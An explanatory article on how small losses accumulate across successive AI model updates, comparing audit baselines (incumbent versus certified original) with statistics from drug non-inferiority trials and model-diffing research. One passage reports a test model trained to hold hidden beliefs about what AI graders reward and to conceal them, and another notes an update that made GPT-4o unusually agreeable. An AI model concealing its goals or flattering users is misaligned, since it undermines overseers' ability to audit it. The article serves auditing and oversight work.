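# Cumulative drift in updated AI models and the choice of audit baseline

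## How an updated model is checked, and how small losses add up

Cumulative drift in an AI model is the total difference between the version that passed an audit and the version in use after a series of updates. An auditor usually examines only one version, but the developer keeps changing the model for as long as people use it. If a reviewer compares each new version only with the one it replaces, small losses can each pass review and still add up to a large one. Statisticians had the same problem earlier in drug trials, where each new drug is compared with the last one, and much of the vocabulary comes from those trials.

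### What an audit certifies

An audit measures a model's outputs against a standard. It might check how often the model refuses harmful requests, or whether it treats job applicants differently based on their names. The full audit is the complete assessment behind a certificate, and the certified original is the version that passed it. Strictly speaking, the certificate covers only that version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

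Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and ran the exercise three times over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth still ran under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year, so existing rules already allow a gap this long.

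### What counts as an update

The most common kind of update is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Further reinforcement learning adjusts the model by rewarding outputs that score well. Quantization stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision so that it costs less to run, but the rounding can unintentionally change some of its answers. In continual learning, the developer keeps training the model on data from its own use and may produce new versions every month or more often.

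A "locked" model, unlike a continually learning one, never changes. When Feng (2020) wrote *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required medical algorithms to stay locked after approval. A locked model can still get worse as patients and clinical practice change.

Some updates don't change the model's weights. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools, can change its behaviour through a new prompt, memory or tool. A provider can also change safety filters or default settings without renaming the model.

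### How a candidate is accepted

The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the updated version the developer wants to replace it with. A reviewer compares the candidate with a baseline, which may be the incumbent, the certified original or another standard. The tolerance, ε, is the largest loss the reviewer will accept.

Lonkar sets out a careful form of the procedure. The developer freezes the candidate, and everyone commits in advance to the measures, the baseline and the tolerances. After that, the auditor draws test cases that nobody used in building the candidate and runs both versions on them. If the developer sees the results and adjusts the candidate, the adjusted version must be tested on new cases. A candidate that passes goes first to limited use under observation. Lonkar argues for this procedure on statistical grounds and has not tried it on a working agent.

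Since a sample of test cases gives only an estimate, the reviewer also needs a rule for uncertainty, and the usual one is the non-inferiority test. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, state it for drugs. Let C be the true score of the baseline and T that of the candidate. The test starts from the presumption that the candidate is worse by at least the tolerance:

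C − T ≥ ε

The data have to overturn that presumption. The reviewer computes a confidence interval for C − T and accepts the candidate if the upper end lies below the tolerance ε. If the tolerance is 1 point and the measured loss is 0.4, a candidate with an interval from −0.1 to 0.9 passes. A smaller sample could give the same measured loss with an interval from −0.5 to 1.3, and the candidate would then fail because the upper end exceeds 1.

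*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) stresses that passing a non-inferiority test shows that a new treatment is not "unacceptably worse" than the standard one, which is different from showing that it is "at least as good as" the standard. A large enough trial can show that a drug is both non-inferior and worse. How much loss gets through depends on the tolerance. In Fleming's example of an antibiotic trial with 300 patients, a standard cure rate of 80% and a tolerance of 15 percentage points, a new drug that is truly 10 points worse passes 18% of the time.

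### Ten updates that all pass

Losses can build up even without sampling error, and the mechanism is easier to see without it. Suppose that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, that the tolerance is 1 point, that each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.8 points, and that the reviewer can measure all of this exactly. If the developer adopts ten such updates, the figures are as follows.

| After update | Refusal rate | Loss against the incumbent | Loss against the certified original |
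|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 96.4% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 94.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 90.0% | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |

A reviewer who compares each candidate with the incumbent sees a loss of 0.8 points each time and passes all ten candidates. After the tenth update, the model answers 10 harmful requests in 100, up from 2. If the reviewer compares with the certified original instead, the second update fails because the loss has reached 1.6 points, and the model continues to refuse 97.2% of harmful requests. From then on, a candidate must refuse at least 97% to pass. In general, n passes against the incumbent guarantee only that the total loss is no more than n × ε, here 10 points.

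Much depends on the assumption that every update loses. Let each one instead move the refusal rate by 0.8 points up or down with equal chance, independently of the others. The expected total change is then zero. The variances of the steps add, so the standard deviation after ten updates is 0.8 × √10, or about 2.5 points. Roughly 38% of such series end more than a point below the start, which takes six or more downward steps out of ten, but only one series in 1,024 falls the full 8 points. (This treats the score as free to move either way. A rate that starts at 98% has just two points of room above it, so gains run out before losses do.)

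Even a small average loss per update eventually exceeds the random variation, because the average loss accumulates in proportion to the number of updates, while random variation grows with the square root of that number. If each update loses 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the expected total loss and its standard deviation are both 3.2 points after 16 updates. After 100 updates, the expected loss is 20 points and the standard deviation is 8.

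Drift of this kind also requires losses small enough to fit within the tolerance. If every update raised or lowered the score by 0.8 points and the tolerance were 0.5 points, an exact check against the incumbent would block every loss and allow every gain, so the model could only improve.

Losses might share a direction even when no one intends harm. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, mention a manufacturer who keeps making a product simpler or cheaper by using fewer measurements, and a developer who repeatedly overfits, so that each version learns quirks of the training data that do not carry over to new patients.

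### Quality, behaviour and weights

The refusal rate measures quality, so a change in it is either an improvement or a loss. A reviewer could also count how many answers changed, for better or worse, or measure how far the weights moved. People call all three "drift", but a model can change a lot by one measure and little by another.

The usual measure of changed behaviour is the disagreement rate ρ, the share of inputs on which two versions give different answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, applies it to the kind of response a system gives, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A value above zero "is not itself a failure", since the new response may be better. Used this way, the measure does not detect a change in the content of an answer when both versions answer.

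Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a language model from the Qwen family on medicine and tested it on multiple-choice questions outside the declared medical scope. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of the answers changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% of answers went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. A non-inferiority test on accuracy would measure only the small net gain, even though users who relied on the 3.3% would now get wrong answers.

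If every answer is scored as either right or wrong, accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that changed (the disagreement rate). Balachandran builds on this in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), where the reviewer can pass an update without finding out which answers are correct when the disagreement rate is reliably below the tolerance.

Changes in quality and behaviour also add up differently. Quality changes add exactly, so gains cancel losses. A changed answer is not cancelled by a change to another answer, although it may later change back. If each of ten updates altered a random 10% of answers and none reverted, 65% would differ from the original model's, possibly even if the average score never changed. Real updates may well change fewer. Usama and Qadir prove that a small shift in a model's option scores can change only those decisions where the top two options were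 already close, so successive small updates may keep flipping the same answers. Even so, a model whose score returns to its starting value may answer differently from the one the auditor certified.

Comparing weights is a poor way to tell whether a model's behaviour or internal activity has changed. Quantization rounds nearly every weight and may leave most answers as they were. When Usama and Qadir kept a model unchanged but grouped its requests into different batches, which alters the rounding inside the computation, the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended chat responses changed. The model's internal activity, the values it computes while processing an input, can shift in the same way without an update. Identical weights files therefore don't guarantee identical behaviour, and an auditor who measures behaviour needs to know how often one version's responses differ between runs before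 attributing a change to an update.

### Where the term bio-creep comes from

Bio-creep is gradual decline through a series of approvals, each granted because the new product was judged not much worse than the last. D'Agostino and colleagues used the term five years before Fleming, whom machine-learning papers tend to cite for it. Fleming himself writes that the outcome "has been called" bio-creep. D'Agostino and colleagues describe a slightly inferior treatment becoming the comparator for the next trial, and so on until the comparators are no better than a placebo. They recommend always comparing with the best treatment available.

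Fleming illustrates the danger with a near miss involving drugs against fungal infection. The first drug was approved in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients. The second matched it, with a success rate of 49%. In a later trial, which defined success differently, the third reached 23.7% against 30.1% for the second, and the confidence interval allowed for a shortfall of up to 12 points. An FDA advisory committee found that evidence inadequate in 2001. The drug could have passed if the tolerance had been 15 points, and a fourth would then have needed to come close only to the third. Fleming thinks the harm is already visible in ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of these after generations of such trials.

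The decline is not inevitable. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, treat it as a possible outcome of a series of trials in which each drug is slightly worse than the one before. They note that its speed depends on, among other things, how the true effects of new drugs are distributed and which comparator is chosen.

Feng and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. In 2019 the FDA had proposed letting makers of medical software release updates on their own under a protocol agreed in advance, and the three statisticians asked what such a protocol should test. They treated each update like a new drug in a trial, acceptable if it was no more than ε worse on any measure and better on at least one. Performance can still decline under this rule. If one update gains half a point on the first measure and loses a point on the second, and the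 next loses a point on the first and gains half a point on the second, both measures end up half a point lower. They consider the risk greater than with drugs because software can be changed quickly and the developer can see earlier results before proposing the next version. In their simulations, checking updates only against the latest approved version did allow this kind of decline.

### The baselines in dispute

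An incremental baseline is always the incumbent, so it changes with every accepted update, while a fixed reference remains the certified original. (Feng and colleagues call these policies "Reset" and "Baseline", respectively.) Combined schemes use both. Lonkar, for example, measures improvement against the incumbent but holds protected capabilities to a fixed reference. Lonkar also allows rebasing, in which a later version replaces that reference after a further test.

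Supporters of the three disagree about whether small accepted changes add up in practice. If real updates mostly cancel out, or mostly improve the model, comparison with the incumbent misses little. They also disagree about whether the original is still a usable baseline once developers have changed the model on purpose. Usama and Qadir address this by having the developer declare before training where behaviour may change. Finally, they disagree about the work involved. Someone has to keep the old version running, find fresh test cases and judge the answers, and there may be more answers to judge the further a model has moved from the original.

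## The case for comparing each update with the previous version

The case for an incremental baseline starts from the fact that a developer deciding on a release can only replace the incumbent or keep it. If the reviewer rejects a candidate, users keep getting the incumbent's answers, not those of the certified original, which may have left service long ago. Users therefore gain or lose the difference between the candidate and the incumbent.

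Suppose that the original refused 98% of harmful requests and that a new test shows the incumbent refusing only 95%. A candidate that refuses 96.5% would be an improvement for everyone who uses the system. Against the original, with a tolerance of 1 point, it fails, and unless the developer can restore an earlier version, the worse model stays in use. (This can only happen if the incumbent itself falls short of the original by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, any candidate that beats the incumbent passes against the original too.)

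### What the incumbent offers as a baseline

Comparing each update with the previous version helps protect improvements made since the original. Suppose the original model refused 90% of harmful requests, later versions raised that to 98%, and the next candidate would refuse only 91%. The candidate would pass a check against the original but fail one against the previous version. This protection is limited because each accepted update can lower the score by up to the allowed tolerance, and the next update is then compared with that lower score.

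People who use a model have also adapted to its current version, and an average score can hide what they lose in an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied successive releases of open-weight models. In five ordinary updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on a set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. A developer who still has the old version running can send some requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests most likely to have got worse, but only one of the three cases they single out showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Going back to the old version also loses answers that the new one gets right.

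Neighbouring versions are easier to compare because they are usually alike. Some of Sheng and Lu's measures compare the scores that two models give to each token (a word or piece of a word), which requires the models to share a vocabulary. These measures still worked for version 0.3 of one Mistral model, which kept all the tokens of version 0.2 and added 768. They did not work between Llama 2 and Llama 3, because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size. Comparing internal activity directly was possible for only three of the five ordinary updates, because the other two had changed the model's internal dimensions.

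Comparing each update with the previous version also makes faults easier to trace. If a fault appears between versions 6 and 7, engineers have only one set of changes to search, whereas comparing version 7 with the original would leave them to search every update in between. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs successive versions of a text classifier on the same stored test set. In a pilot with four versions, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 came from quantization. Comparing only the first and last versions could not have shown which update introduced each regression.

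### How DISCERN certifies an update

The most developed version of the incremental approach is DISCERN, the protocol that Balachandran sets out in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. It applies to tasks where each answer can be scored, most simply as right or wrong. If two versions give the same answer to an input, they are both right or both wrong, and the input contributes nothing to the difference in their error rates. Let Δ be the candidate's error rate minus the incumbent's. Then

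Δ = (share of inputs that only the incumbent gets right) − (share that only the candidate gets right)

Both shares consist entirely of disagreements, which is why accuracy cannot fall by more than the disagreement rate ρ.

The reviewer first runs both versions on current traffic and records how often their answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After each input, the reviewer recalculates a confidence interval for the disagreement rate ρ. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, so a reviewer who keeps checking it and stops at a convenient moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time. DISCERN instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with the stated probability, all of them contain the true value, so the reviewer can stop at any point. Once the upper end of the interval falls below the tolerance ε,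 the reviewer certifies the update without labeling any inputs.

If the versions disagree too often for that, the reviewer has to pay people to establish the right answers, or labels. DISCERN requires labels only for a random sample of the disagreements. If the reviewer labels one disagreement in four, each labelled case counts four times, which keeps the estimate of Δ unbiased. The reviewer can use another model to choose which disagreements to label more often. A poor choice wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. However, the selection must not depend on how the answer turned out. For example, labelling an input because a user complained about it will bias the estimate.

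The reviewer certifies the update when the whole interval for Δ lies below ε, and raises an alarm when the whole interval lies above zero. If the true loss is between zero and ε, either verdict would be correct.

### The number of labels

Balachandran shows that the number of labels needed is of the order of ρ²/ε². Suppose the two versions disagree on 5% of inputs (ρ) and the tolerance is 1 point (ε), so that 1,000 inputs contain 50 disagreements. If the candidate is as good as the incumbent, each version wins about 25 of them. If it is a point worse, the incumbent wins 30 and the candidate 20. The reviewer is in effect trying to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, and the number of tosses needed grows with the square of ρ/ε.

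Here (ρ/ε)² is 25, so the number of labels needed is 25 times a factor that depends on the required confidence. A reviewer who labels inputs without first checking for disagreement needs about 20 times as many, because the two versions disagree on only one input in 20. Choosing inputs more cleverly can't improve much on (ρ/ε)², because the unlabelled traffic looks the same whether or not the coin is fair.

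Balachandran tested the protocol on 785 pairs of incumbent and candidate models. In 715 pairs, the models were small classifiers built on fixed representations of text, documents or images, and in the other 70 they were fine-tuned language models. The right answers were known for all the test data, so Balachandran could replay the inputs as more than 14,000 streams, audit each one and check the verdict. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates certified the update without any labels. A further 163 audits had disagreement rates too high for the label-free route and needed a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when the reviewer labelled every input. Any comparison of this kind also requires running both models.

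The alarms also worked. They went off within 5,000 inputs in 651 of the 660 streams in which the candidate had lost at least 2 points, and in none of the 2,406 streams without a true loss. One of the damaging updates, a compression method that halves the rank of a classifier's weights, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, though an engineer might expect it to be as harmless as quantization.

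The experiments support labelling only disagreements more directly than they support the square law. At a tolerance of 1 point, the number of labels rose in proportion to ρ, not ρ². A second term in Balachandran's upper bound, of order ρ/ε, accounts for this at the low disagreement rates in the tests.

The results have larger limits too. The language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they only classified film reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic. None of the updates used preference training or reinforcement learning, which developers use to shape a chat model's behaviour. The theory requires a loss that depends only on the prediction and the right answer. Balachandran extends it to smooth functions of a model's numerical output, such as some measures of calibration, but the theory still doesn't cover open-ended text graded by a judge. It would cover a refusal rate only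 if a fixed rule could classify each response as a refusal or not.

Changing traffic also makes the intervals less reliable. When Balachandran shifted the mix of inputs during an audit, the intervals missed the moving target in 6.4% of streams under gradual change and 15.9% under sudden bursts, against a nominal 5%. When the calculation restarted every 2,000 inputs, the intervals missed the target in 0.01% of these shorter windows under gradual change and 6.5% under bursts.

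### Correct certificates and cumulative loss

A model that receives many updates goes through many audits, each with some chance of a false verdict. Proposition 13 in *Pay Only for Disagreement* limits the chance of any false verdict across the whole series. The reviewer sets a total, say 5%, and gives each audit a share inversely proportional to the square of the audit's number. The allowed chance of error is then 3.0% for the first audit, 0.8% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. Although the tenth audit is allowed only a hundredth of the first audit's chance of error, it needs only about twice as many labels, given the same disagreement rate and tolerance.

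Balachandran writes that this schedule "already rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense", meaning across the series as a whole. The proposition does establish, with 95% confidence, that no update with a loss above its tolerance gets a certificate. But bio-creep can happen even when every certificate is correct. If ten updates each lose 0.9ε, all ten can be correctly certified and the total loss is 9ε.

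Some of these losses would set off an alarm before the update was certified. When the reviewer is buying labels and the true loss is 0.9ε, the alarm will usually come first because the interval has to shrink much less to exclude zero than to exclude ε. The label-free route offers no such protection. An update that changes 0.9% of answers, all from right to wrong, stays below a 1-point tolerance, and given enough traffic the reviewer will certify it without looking at any answers. Balachandran reports certificates for updates with real losses of between half a point and one point, and presents them as a consequence of testing for non-inferiority.

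The proposition guarantees the n × ε limit on the total loss even though each audit uses only a sample, but this same limit allowed an 8-point fall in ten updates. The schedule divides the error probability among the updates but gives each one the full tolerance. A reviewer could also divide the tolerance, allowing each of ten updates a tenth of a point, which would cap the total loss at 1 point. Under the square law, an audit that needs labels would then need up to a hundred times as many labels, and fewer updates would qualify for the label-free route.

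A supporter of the incremental baseline can answer that ordinary updates don't lose 0.9ε each time. In Balachandran's tests, seven routine kinds of update, including quantization and retraining on slightly different data, had a median loss of zero. But each test covered a single update, and none followed a model through a series of accepted changes.

### Adding up the changes between consecutive versions

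Comparisons between consecutive versions give some information about the whole chain. *RADE* recommends measuring the disagreement rate between each version and the next, using a regression set (test inputs kept from one update to the next) and fresh inputs that reflect changes in use. If an answer differs between the first version and the last, it must have changed in at least one update. The sum of the consecutive disagreement rates is therefore an upper limit on the disagreement rate between the first version and the last, provided that all the rates refer to the same mix of inputs.

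This limit is tight when updates are very small. If ten updates each change no more than 0.05% of answers, the current version differs from the original on at most 0.5%. On a right-or-wrong task, the reviewer knows that accuracy has fallen by no more than half a percentage point since certification, without labelling anything or running the original again. With larger updates, the limit soon becomes uninformative. If ten updates each change 10% of answers, the limit is 100%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

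With open-ended text, variation between runs of a single version raises the limit further. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeating a question to the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At the lower rate, this variation adds 28 percentage points to the limit over ten comparisons, even if no update has changed anything.

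Kaplan's remedy is to compare rates of behaviour instead of individual answers and to measure the noise first. The reviewer draws two samples from one unchanged model, and the method should find no difference between them. The reviewer then compares the model before and after an update, using the same AI judge to grade both sets of answers. If the judge has the same biases both times, they cancel. The need for the same judge favours comparisons close together in time, since the judge is a model that its provider may update or retire.

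On two small models, Kaplan's method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. A shift of 1 point per update could go undetected every time. After ten such updates, comparing the current version with the original would show a shift of 10 points, well within the method's range.

### Model diffing

All of these measures require the reviewer to decide in advance what to count. Model diffing is a search for changes that nobody thought to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, defines it as looking for differences between two models' features or circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that occurs with something recognisable, such as a mention of a disease, and a circuit is a group of connected features that carry out part of a computation. Researchers also use the term for comparisons of behaviour alone.

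To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models, so researchers can see which entries both models use and which only one uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues for such comparisons on the grounds that, as models grow more complex, finding out what changed becomes more valuable than analysing each new model exhaustively. This reasoning fits well with comparing each update with the previous version.

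A feature that appears only in the new version may not come from the update. New text can bring out features that the old model would also have shown. In one method described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers therefore retrain the dictionary on the old model with the new data, on the new model with the old data, and on the new model with the new data. They attribute a feature to the fine-tuning only if it appears solely when the new model is combined with the new data. The dictionary itself can also create differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the crosscoder's training objective left no features exclusive to either model.

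An outside auditor often can't see a model's internal activity and has to work from its answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. They gave both revisions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a clustering program grouped similar differences. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, for example that the preview uses tables more often, and an AI judge tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

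The method detected changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formulas in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, from 5.2% to 11.1%. It also detected harmful advice from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of test cases.

Kempf and colleagues tested a subtler change, using a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither their method nor a second one based on a sparse autoencoder found the assumption, because the model never stated it in response to these prompts. Both methods instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues do not consider either method tested well enough to serve as an audit by itself.

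With a little more access, an auditor can catch changes that rarely show up in a model's answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on ordinary web text, noted which tokens' scores had risen most at each position, and counted how often each of those tokens appeared. One test used a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The resulting list of tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" was high on the list because the model believed that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The choice of text matters, however, as a belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

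These studies compare versions that differ enough for the change to be detected, but a gradual change might be missed. If the rise in tables from 0.7% to 13.9% had been spread evenly over ten updates, each comparison of 1,000 answers would have contained about 13 additional tables, which might be too few to form a separate group. A reviewer also cannot reconstruct the total change from the ten lists of differences, because a later update may reverse or extend an earlier change, and the lists do not show how much of each change remains.

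Tracing a fault to a single update can also go wrong if earlier updates contributed to the fault without visibly changing the answers. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a model that reasons before it answers on medical advice, and varied the share of the advice that was harmful. Until that share reached three quarters, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, and the change emerged at 90%. But the internal activity shifted steadily as the share rose, and so did the answers when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. The copies were separate fine-tunes, so they don't show what happens over successive updates. If a chain of updates behaved the same way, though, several comparisons in a row would find no change in the answers, and the reviewer would then blame the last update for a shift to which all of them had contributed. Comparing the answers with the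 original model's would not give an earlier warning either, unless the reviewer also tested with the reasoning switched off or examined the internal activity.

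## The case for comparing every update with the certified original

A certificate describes one version of a model, but people rely on it long after the audit. A hospital or regulator wants to know whether the auditor's findings still hold for the version in use. Checking only the latest update can't settle this, because earlier updates also changed the model after the audit. Supporters of a fixed reference therefore compare each proposed update with the certified original.

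### What the certificate covers

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a claim such as "this model refuses harmful requests" into the claim that an auditor tested a system and found that it refused them, and the claim that people who use the model today reach that same system. An update can make the second claim false while the first stays true. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name never changed, so researchers who had tested it shortly before the update could not know whether their findings still applied.

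According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a certificate stands if the system is still the one the auditor certified, and a changed system needs a new certificate. Read strictly, this rule would require a full audit after every update. A fixed reference relaxes the rule by letting the certificate apply as long as the current version stays within the tolerance ε of the certified one. An incremental baseline, which compares each version with the one before it, supports this conclusion less directly. After ten updates, the reviewer has compared ten pairs of versions, but only the first pair includes the certified model.

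The certified system includes more than the model's weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also count the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the safety filters, the sampling settings, the hardware and the serving software. Between March and May 2026, they sent a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the configuration identifier that OpenAI returned with each response. Across 69,600 responses, even the most stable name had 37 different identifiers, and no identifier accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. Four of the six names were dated snapshots, which many auditors treat as fixed. OpenAI does not fully explain what the identifier means, so the variety doesn't prove that the weights changed. But an auditor can't use the name or the identifier to confirm that the certified system is still running.

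### One tolerance for the whole series

Let C₀ be the certified original's score and Cₙ the score of the version in use after n updates. If every check against the original is correct, then

C₀ − Cₙ < ε

however large n is. Checks against the incumbent guarantee only n × ε, unless the reviewer divides the tolerance among the updates.

When every update is compared with the certified original, early losses reduce how much later updates can lose, and a candidate close to the tolerance needs a larger test. The number of test cases required grows with the inverse square of the distance between the candidate's true loss and the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, a candidate that is 0.8 points below the original therefore needs about 25 times as many test cases as a candidate that equals the original.

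A fixed reference also limits the damage from a wrong verdict. Suppose a bad candidate passes the third check by luck. With an incremental baseline, that candidate becomes the standard for the fourth check, and no later check will measure its loss. If the reference is fixed, the fourth candidate must also come close to the original, so the reviewer gets another chance to find the loss.

Feng and colleagues worry about developers who use earlier verdicts to shape each proposal, which needn't involve bad intent. A company trying to cut its running costs might learn from past approvals that a loss of 0.8 points passes, and then look for the cheapest version that loses no more than that. It can do this at every update if each new version is compared with the incumbent, but only once if each is compared with the original.

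Even so, the reviewer has to limit what a developer can gain from repeated attempts. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a slightly unacceptable candidate, a developer who submits 20 such candidates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### Why the steps do not give the total

The sum of the consecutive disagreement rates is an upper limit on the total because, for any three versions A, B and C,

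ρ(A, C) ≤ ρ(A, B) + ρ(B, C)

This is the triangle inequality, named after the fact that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. It also gives a lower limit, so if one update changes 10% of answers and the next changes 3%, the two together change between 7% and 13%.

The drift from each update adds up to the total drift only if each update changes different answers and no later update changes them back. Usama and Qadir found that updates often affect the same answers. When they fine-tuned models on medicine or law, 74–85% of the answers that changed outside the declared scope also changed in at least two other fine-tuned versions. In a series of four updates, their summed limit was about three times the drift they measured directly.

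Adding up the changes measured at each update also adds up their margins of error. Suppose that each of ten updates changes 5 answers out of 1,000. The 95% upper limit on the share of answers changed is about 1.05% for each update, and the ten limits add up to 10.5%. If no answer changed twice, comparing the latest version directly with the certified original on the same inputs would find 50 changed answers, with an upper limit of a little over 6%.

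For Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), even the sum is not a valid limit. KL is a common measure of change in a model's output probabilities, and developers often use it in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to an earlier version. If P gives the old probabilities and Q the new ones,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

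KL does not obey the triangle inequality, as can be seen with two bell curves. If both have standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, the KL between them is d²/(2σ²), so it grows with the square of the shift. A step of 0.01 nats moves the centre by about 0.14σ. Ten such steps in one direction move it by 1.4σ, which gives a KL of 1.0 nat from the original, while the ten steps sum to only 0.1. If the steps had alternated in direction, the KL from the original would have been zero. A reviewer who knows only the ten KL values therefore can't tell whether their sum is higher or lower than the KL from the original.

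Usama and Qadir's result that a small shift can change only close decisions also has a version for KL. If g is the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two choices on an input, an update can change the decision only if its KL on that input is at least g²/2. A step of 0.01 nats can therefore change only decisions where the gap is at most 14 percentage points. If the KL from the original reaches 1.0 nat after ten such steps, the bound allows any decision to change, however large the original gap.

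A reviewer can validly add the steps using total variation distance, but the resulting limit is loose. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two versions give to any set of outputs. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the total distance can't exceed the sum of the distances for each step. Each of those can't exceed the square root of half the step's KL. For a step of 0.01 nats the limit is 7.1 percentage points, so for ten steps it is 71. In the bell-curve example, the true distance is 52. The reviewer can avoid this looseness by comparing the current version directly with the original.

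### Keeping the original runnable

To compare an update directly with the certified original, someone has to preserve the original model's prompts, tools, filters and sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks each token) as well as its weights, and also keep the grader. The reviewer then runs both versions on the same inputs, scores the answers with that grader and calculates the difference in scores.

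The original's old score can't replace a new run of the original on the current test. Suppose the original scored 98% at certification and a candidate scores 95% on a newer test. The candidate may be worse, or the test may be harder. If the original scores 95.5% on the newer test, most of the apparent loss came from the test.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or sampling settings can change the responses enough for a test to wrongly report a substituted model. If the developer changes the prompt as part of an update, the original should keep its old prompt and the candidate should use the new one, because the certificate covers the whole system. Running the new weights with the old prompt as well would help show whether the weights or the prompt caused a difference.

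The reviewer also has to allow for differences between runs of the same model. In Usama and Qadir's tests, regrouping the requests changed 0.4–1.2% of multiple-choice answers and about 4–7% of short free-form answers. A reviewer who compares individual answers can't certify a disagreement rate below this noise.

Reviewers should be able to run the certified original, although it would be cheaper to save its answers once and then retire it. Saved answers remain useful for inputs the original has already seen, and a new grader can score them again. But if someone discovers a new way around a model's safety training, the reviewer needs the original's responses to prompts that did not exist when it was certified. Saved answers are also of little use for conversations and tasks with several steps, where each input depends on what the model did before.

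The reviewer needs new inputs even if the type of test stays the same. The verdict on one set of inputs decides which version the next update builds on, so later versions depend on those inputs. Usama and Qadir show that the reviewer must then collect fresh inputs or allow for every possible sequence of earlier verdicts. With four candidates per update, the second option divides the permitted chance of error at the fifth update by 4⁵, or 1,024. Feng and colleagues also rely on newly collected data for their tests. Before retiring the original, a developer could have it answer a large secret reserve of inputs, and the reviewer could use part of the reserve at each update. This would work only for tests that the reviewer had foreseen, and only until the reserve ran out.

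In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the company's commitments "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". An auditor would need the rest of the certified system as well as the weights, and keeping the weights does not give outsiders access to them. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still use that model and others can request access through the API (the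 interface that programs use), but the company has not promised this for every model. A periodic audit would be less demanding than public access, since the original would have to run only while the reviewer tests a candidate.

### Model equality testing

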